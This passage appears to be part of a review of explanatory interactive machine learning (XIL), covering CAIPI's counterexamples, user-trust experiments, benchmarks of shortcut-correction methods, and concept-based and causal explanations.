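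The main drawback is effort. The summaries in these experiments usually had between 5 and 30 rules, and the user has to reconsider them as the classifier changes. They also take longer to compute than an explanation of a single prediction. They are approximate, because the decision trees behind them usually matched the classifier with an F1 score above 80%, so a rule can be wrong about the classifier as well as about the world. Popordanoska and colleagues consider the effort worthwhile where overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences. They suggest mixing the two methods, with the system choosing most queries and showing a global explanation periodically, on request, or when new labels have stopped changing the model much. They argue that adding global explanations would not be enough if the system still chose every query, because the queries would keep missing the same regions.

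A safeguard that takes less effort is to check the model's predictions on ten random examples, as in the third question of the 2019 questionnaire. If a model is wrong on 30% of examples, ten random ones will include at least one error 97% of the time. The check is less likely to catch errors on rare classes. Red points make up just under a tenth of the synthetic data, so more than a third of random samples of ten would contain none.

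### When people give feedback

According to the theory behind XIL, people will trust a model more appropriately if they can correct it as well as understand it. In several later experiments, researchers asked participants for feedback, but no correction to an explanation changed a real model.

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) came closest to testing a working active learner. In its experiment, 36 online workers judged whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year, while a classifier retrained after every label. Twelve participants only gave labels, twelve also saw the classifier's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it. Everyone answered 20 queries from an early, weak classifier and 20 from a later one with an accuracy of about 80%. People in the third group could rate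 and comment on the explanations, but only their labels were used for training. The experiment therefore tested the effect of seeing explanations while teaching a model, but not the effect of correcting them.

Explanations brought people's trust closer to the classifier's quality. On a five-point scale, people who only gave labels trusted the weak classifier slightly more than the strong one (3.14 against 3.00). With explanations, trust was 2.42 for the weak classifier and 2.99 for the strong one, and this change in the gap was significant (β = 0.70, p = 0.03). As in the Darmstadt study, the benefit came from lower trust in the weak classifier, while trust in the strong one did not increase.

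Explanations also had drawbacks. Participants who had done poorly on practice questions were more likely to accept a wrong prediction when it came with an explanation, while those who had done well were less likely to (β = −0.89, p = 0.05 for the interaction). Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, and it gives some support to the fear Teso and Kersting expressed in their preprint that explanations can make some users worse teachers. Explanations also increased reported workload, but only among people with some experience of AI (β = 1.30, p = 0.04), and reduced satisfaction among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations did not make the classifier more accurate. The subgroup results are tentative because each group had twelve people and the study tested several interactions.

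The comments also show what people would correct if they could. Most often, in 81 comments, they asked to give a feature more or less weight. In another 28, they asked to remove, reverse or add a feature. Of these requests, CAIPI's corrections handle only the removals.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied how correcting a system affects users' trust in it. They showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. Half the participants only said whether each result was right. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system would learn from their corrections. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance so that accuracy rose, stayed constant or fell over three rounds.

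In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected a system's errors trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01, η² = 0.049) and thought it less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01, η² = 0.035) than people who didn't, whether or not the system improved. The researchers had expected people to trust a system more if it seemed to respond to their corrections. The effects were modest, and feedback explained about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable. If so, asking for corrections would lower trust in good and bad models alike, whereas XIL is meant to help people match their trust to a model's quality. But the participants corrected the system's outputs and never saw its reasons.

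Six years later, the same team addressed that gap with three experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The first used the face detector again, with 107 participants, some of them from the 2020 data. It tested the effect of making corrections separately from the effect of believing that the system learned from them. The belief made no difference. The abstract states that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results are weaker. The effect on trust was not significant, and the researchers treat the effect on perceived accuracy as not significant either (p = 0.050). The only clear difference was that people who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system changed over time (p < 0.05, η² = 0.037). The 2020 finding is therefore less well supported than the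 abstract implies.

The other two experiments are more relevant to XIL because they involved explanations. A classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group gave the system no feedback, a second corrected its decisions and rated the words, and a third also edited the list. Among 144 online workers, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.431) or perceived accuracy (p = 0.389). It also had no significant effect on either measure among 94 computing students (p = 0.226 and p = 0.422).

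Honeycutt and colleagues think subjectivity explains the difference. People can reasonably disagree about which five words are most relevant, but not about whether a face is in the box, so editing the word list may feel less like correcting errors. That is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in material and in whether people saw explanations, as the researchers acknowledge. A more troubling result for XIL is that participants in all groups thought the text classifier became more accurate from round to round (η² = 0.166 in the first text experiment and 0.045 in the second), even though its accuracy stayed at 80% and they saw its explanations throughout.

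In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, again including Teso, tested whether the order of a model's mistakes distorts trust or feedback. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box presented as the model's explanation for detecting a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people each saw the same 40 images, with the errors mostly early, evenly spread or mostly late. In the second, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between.

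Order had no detectable effect on reported trust in either experiment (p = .909 and p = .821), and its effects on behaviour were small. The clearest was in the first experiment, on difficult images with a misplaced box, where people's final boxes overlapped the model's by 19% if most errors had come early, compared with 24% in the other two groups. In both experiments, order also slightly changed how far people's accuracy dropped from correct boxes to misplaced ones, but inconsistently, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be noise. These results are reassuring about order, but every participant made corrections, so the study can't show whether correcting changes trust. It also doesn't answer the objection about narrative bias, which concerns mistakes the user never sees.

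The study does measure how well people correct explanations. When the model's box was in the wrong place, the participants' boxes covered an average of 69% of the correct area in both experiments. The images were deliberately hard and the participants had little time, but the simulated users in the CAIPI experiments would have scored 100%.

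## What did later researchers make of the idea?

In August 2020, Schramowski and colleagues published a much longer paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and described the AIES paper as its preliminary version. The longer paper extended XIL from toy images to a real laboratory problem, and most later work follows its approach rather than the AIES paper's.

### Sugar beet leaves on agar

The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot. The researchers cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and recorded them over five days in ordinary colour and with a hyperspectral camera, which captures many more wavelengths. A convolutional neural network reached 99% accuracy on the hyperspectral data, averaged over the two classes. This was suspiciously good, because only about half of the infected samples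 had visible symptoms.

To find out why, the researchers used Grad-CAM, an explanation method that produces a heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. The map covered large areas of the leaf for healthy samples but covered the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the signal was real, but it would be useless in a field.

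A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was never a valid reason. The researchers turned this judgement into masks and retrained the network with a version of the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the input:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k \log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

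This penalty differs from the original in using $h_{nd}$, the value of feature $d$ in that layer for image $n$, instead of the input value $x_{nd}$, and in using $c_k$ to compensate for the unequal class sizes. Features in this layer represent structures larger than single pixels but still have a position in the image, so a mask can select them.

The heat maps moved onto the leaf, often onto the spots themselves, and accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. The researchers had no test images without the confounder, so they made some by replacing the background with average values. The correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87% when they used the average of the background regions, and from 50%, which is chance, to 82% when they used the average of the whole image. These gains outweighed the four points lost on the original images. The correction was less successful on ordinary colour images, where accuracy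 fell from 89% to 87% and the network kept using some of the background whatever settings the researchers tried.

This is good evidence that an expert's objection to an explanation can improve a model on real data. But the expert hardly interacted with the model, making only one general judgement. The researchers applied that judgement as masks and simulated the rest of the interaction. For the plants, they also used the penalty instead of counterexamples, because the network was differentiable.

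### How counterexamples compare with other methods

As the number of XIL methods grew, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) provided a way to classify them by dividing the XIL loop into four modules. Select chooses the examples, Explain produces the explanations, Obtain collects the user's feedback, and Revise changes the model. In CAIPI, Select picks examples the model is uncertain about, Explain uses LIME, and Revise uses counterexamples.

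The researchers compared CAIPI's counterexamples with five methods that change the training loss instead. Four penalise a network for relying on marked regions and differ mainly in whether they measure that reliance with input gradients, Grad-CAM, influence functions (which estimate the effect of individual training examples) or contextual decomposition (which takes interactions between inputs into account). The fifth, HINT, rewards the network for relying on relevant regions. They tested the methods on decoy versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion photographs, some with coloured patches.

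| Test accuracy | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
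| Trained on images without decoys | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |

The last row gives the comparison missing from the 2019 decoy experiment. Counterexamples recovered all the lost accuracy on the digits and about 95% of it on the clothing. On the skin lesions, no method improved accuracy. The coloured patches there are part of the original photographs, so the researchers could not train a comparison network on clean images. They also found that a network penalised for using the patches relied instead on the dark corners of some photographs.

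Counterexamples did worse when the feedback was incomplete. With masks that covered only part of each decoy, they raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the digits instead of 20, and by 3.4 on the clothing instead of 29.4. The input-gradient penalty still gained 19.6 and 24.2 points. Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete feedback as "nearly on par" with correct feedback for all methods, but their own figures for counterexamples contradict this. They argue convincingly that the model can still use the shortcut because the original images stay in the training set and every altered copy still contains part of the decoy. Counterexamples coped well with arbitrary feedback, which changed accuracy by about a point at most, whereas accuracy with the influence-function penalty fell by 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing.

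Counterexamples also needed the most feedback. The input-gradient penalty overcame the decoys with a few dozen annotated images, while counterexamples took considerably more. This matters for a method meant to save a person's time, but the benchmark did not fully test CAIPI. The researchers selected examples at random for all six methods, and choosing queries well might have narrowed the gap.

A newer comparison, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues' *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026), did vary how images were selected. It tested CAIPI, the input-gradient penalty and a combination of the two on 1,830 photographs, each showing one person whom an annotator had labelled male or female. In each round, the researchers selected five images, either ones the model classified with low confidence or ones it classified correctly with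 high confidence. For CAIPI, they distorted everything outside the person's outline, for example by inverting or shifting the colours.

The corrections often increased the model's focus on the person. When CAIPI used five counterexamples per image and confident selection, the overlap between the highlighted area and the person rose from 0.316 to 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. CAIPI's best accuracy was 75.4%, with one counterexample per image and uncertain selection, a gain of about two correct classifications on the 257 test images.

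Satriani and colleagues conclude that confident predictions are more useful than uncertain ones for XIL. That makes sense for CAIPI, which learns from an explanation only when the prediction is correct. But with CAIPI, selecting confident predictions gave lower accuracy than selecting uncertain ones at every number of counterexamples, so the advantage is only in the explanations.

The evidence on bias is weaker still. Women accounted for 53.8% of the errors before correction and 52.0% after it in the researchers' main example of improvement, the same CAIPI setting that cut accuracy to 66.1%. On 257 images, misclassifications would rise from about 30 men and 35 women to 42 men and 45 women. The errors are slightly more balanced because the model makes more of them in both groups. The masks also count clothing as part of the person, so this feedback can't reduce the model's reliance on clothing.

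### When a network learns to satisfy the explainer

A drop in accuracy is at least visible. It is harder to notice when a correction improves the explanation more than the model. Friedrich and colleagues measured this with a wrong-reason score, the percentage of the decoy area that an explanation highlights. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) followed up by combining several penalties. On the decoy digits, the scores were as follows (lower is better):

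| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Both penalties | 0.0 | 3.1 | 29.6 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Each penalty nearly eliminates the problem when measured by the explainer it uses, but reduces it much less when measured by the others, because training minimises only that explainer's output and explainers measure different things. An input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while LIME measures the effect of removing a component. Suppose a network's output depends on the brightness $x$ of a patch as $1/(1+e^{-10x})$. At $x = 1$ the gradient is only about 0.0005, so a gradient penalty has almost nothing to correct. Yet removing the patch, so that $x = 0$, cuts the output from nearly 1 to 0.5.

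Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting take the remaining scores to mean that the network still relies on the decoys. That is doubtful for the input-gradient penalty, because the corrected network is as accurate on randomly shaded decoys as a network trained without decoys. Some of the remaining LIME score is probably due to LIME's own error. Either way, an explanation that no longer highlights the decoys is weak evidence of a repair if it comes from the explainer used in training. Counterexamples largely avoid this problem because they don't optimise any explainer's output, and they lowered all three scores. Combining penalties also helps but takes more computation.

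In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues argue that methods based on local explanations have to smooth a model heavily to make its explanations match a person's, which harms performance. They instead train the model to withstand changes to the irrelevant features, an approach similar in spirit to CAIPI. They report better results than earlier methods, with the best coming from combining their approach with an earlier explanation-based method.

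In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) went further in the same direction. "Clever Hans" is a common name for models that are right for the wrong reasons, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, alters an image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, either a person or a program, then judges whether the relevant feature has changed. For example, a classifier might stop calling a woman blond when the image is altered to make her look male, even though her hair is the same. The teacher then rejects the change, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label.

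Teso and Kersting had suggested generating only counterexamples that would influence the current model, and Bender and colleagues' method does this by design. The teacher doesn't have to name the confounder or mark any pixels. Bender and colleagues class XIL as an attribution-based approach, which highlights parts of the input. They argue that such highlights can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour and can't show that a feature is absent. They report better results than the alternatives they tested on five data sets, but they didn't compare their method with CAIPI.

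A later comparison, Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), also favours it, as the most consistently effective of five correction methods. The study found explanation-based methods generally better than others. But both researchers had worked on the method, so this is not independent confirmation, and CAIPI was again not tested. They also warn, more usefully for other work, that researchers tuning a method have too few exceptions to choose settings reliably if nearly all the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images.

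### From pixels to concepts

Some mistakes can't be corrected by marking pixels as irrelevant. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate this with images in which each digit has its own colour during training. A network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 23% on test images with different colours. When it misclassified a zero as a nine because the zero had the nines' colour, Grad-CAM highlighted the zero, which was the correct region. Stammer and colleagues call the model "wrong for the right reason", a case that Teso and Kersting had ruled out by definition. Marking the highlighted pixels as irrelevant would teach the network to ignore the digit. A recoloured copy could help, but the user would first have to work out that colour was the problem, which the heat map doesn't show.

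In their solution, one part of the model divides a scene into objects and lists the size, shape, material, colour and position of each. Another part classifies the scene from that list, and the explanation shows which entries mattered. A user can then object to the model's use of "gray" rather than to its use of a region of the image.

The researchers tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes. One class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always gray in training but can be any color in the test. With three classes, correcting an ordinary network's heat maps (visual XIL) barely changed its test accuracy (70.3% to 70.8%), while correcting the concept-based model raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3%. With seven classes, visual XIL raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so the paper's section heading, which states that visual XIL "fails" on these data,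 is too broad.

The simulated user in these tests supplied the true rule for each class, which is far more information than a user gives by objecting to a confounder. A more realistic test used a single rule, that gray should never matter. Accuracy on the class with the gray cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the classes count equally, the other two must have lost about 13 points each on average. A correction that applies to every image at once saves the user a lot of work, but it can also lower accuracy on classes the user isn't checking. The approach also needs a model that already recognises the relevant concepts. In these tests, the component that listed the objects had been trained on labelled scenes of the same kind.

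In their 2022 overview, Teso and colleagues make the general case for concept-based explanations. If an explanation highlights a red sports car, the user can't tell whether the model is responding to a car, a sports car or the colour red.

### Text and causal explanations

Words are easier to interpret than pixels, but correcting them one document at a time is slow. Teso and colleagues describe two alternatives. FIND shows a word cloud for each internal feature of a text classifier and lets the user switch off features irrelevant to the task, such as one that responds to "love" in a spam filter, which affects how every document is classified. HILDIF shows the training examples that most influenced a prediction and lets the user judge whether their influence is justified. It strengthens the examples the user approves by adding copies with synonyms, whereas CAIPI adds copies to weaken a feature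 the user rejects. The overview gives no accuracy figures for either system, but Teso and colleagues report that data augmentation like CAIPI's has worked for debugging simple text classifiers.

Someone making altered copies of a text can delete a word or replace it with a blank. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), a study of language models trained with passages that people marked as reasons, measured the influence of the unmarked words both ways. The two measures were strongly correlated, so the choice may matter little, though the study did not involve an interactive loop.

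With causal explanations, the user corrects a model of causes and effects instead of a list of relevant features. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) builds on an earlier causal version of XIL in which an expert adjusts such a model. In its running example, the system explains that a patient called Hans has poor mobility because his health is poor, and that his health is poor mostly because of his age, although his diet is good. The system derives this wording from a causal graph by comparing each of Hans's values with the population's and checking whether each cause raises or lowers its effect. It uses "because" for causes that push the effect in the observed direction and "although" for those that push it the other way.

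The 2025 paper extends this to causes that act over time, so that today's mobility can depend on last year's health. Dhami and Kersting demonstrate it on 10,000 synthetic patient records with 50 time steps each and on a simple computer game, where the explanations show differences in how two players behave. This advances the explanation half of XIL, but it needs a causal graph, and a wrong graph would give fluent but wrong explanations.

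### Did the paper found XIL?

Outside researchers have treated CAIPI as a standard method with practical drawbacks. Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023), in *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*, credit Teso and Kersting with the XIL framework but object that CAIPI's counterexamples take up disk space, its retraining needs computing power, and the original training data it requires may be unavailable once a model is in use. They fine-tuned a classifier on new images with a combined loss for labels and explanations. With simulated feedback, the overlap between its explanations and the correct regions rose only from 0.10 to 0.127, while its average sensitivity (the share of each condition's cases it detected) stayed at 0.70. Training on explanations alone raised the overlap to 0.18 but cut sensitivity to 0.66. Kadir and colleagues also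 write that users' trust in CAIPI changed through interaction. This overstates the 2019 study, in which the students only watched.

Whether Teso and Kersting founded the field depends on what counts as XIL. The name and the general loop come from their 2019 paper, and Teso and colleagues call CAIPI "the original implementation of XIL". But later researchers have also applied the name to older work. Friedrich and colleagues include the input-gradient penalty of 2017 among XIL methods, though Ross and colleagues developed it separately. Pesenti and colleagues, including Teso, cite the 2015 EluciDebug paper alongside the 2019 one as a source for XIL, and count EluciDebug's success with email filters as a result for XIL.

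Not all researchers in the field use the name, either. Heo and colleagues call the field "machine learning from explanations", and Delzer and Bender complain that researchers working on the same problem use different terms and mostly cite work from their own communities. Much of the work that uses the name comes from Teso, Kersting and their co-authors.

On the narrower definition, Teso and Kersting's contribution was to add explanation corrections to active learning. Later researchers made little use of that combination. The plant study relied on masks, the 2022 benchmark selected its examples at random, and the 2026 gender study got its best explanations by avoiding the uncertain examples that active learning usually selects.
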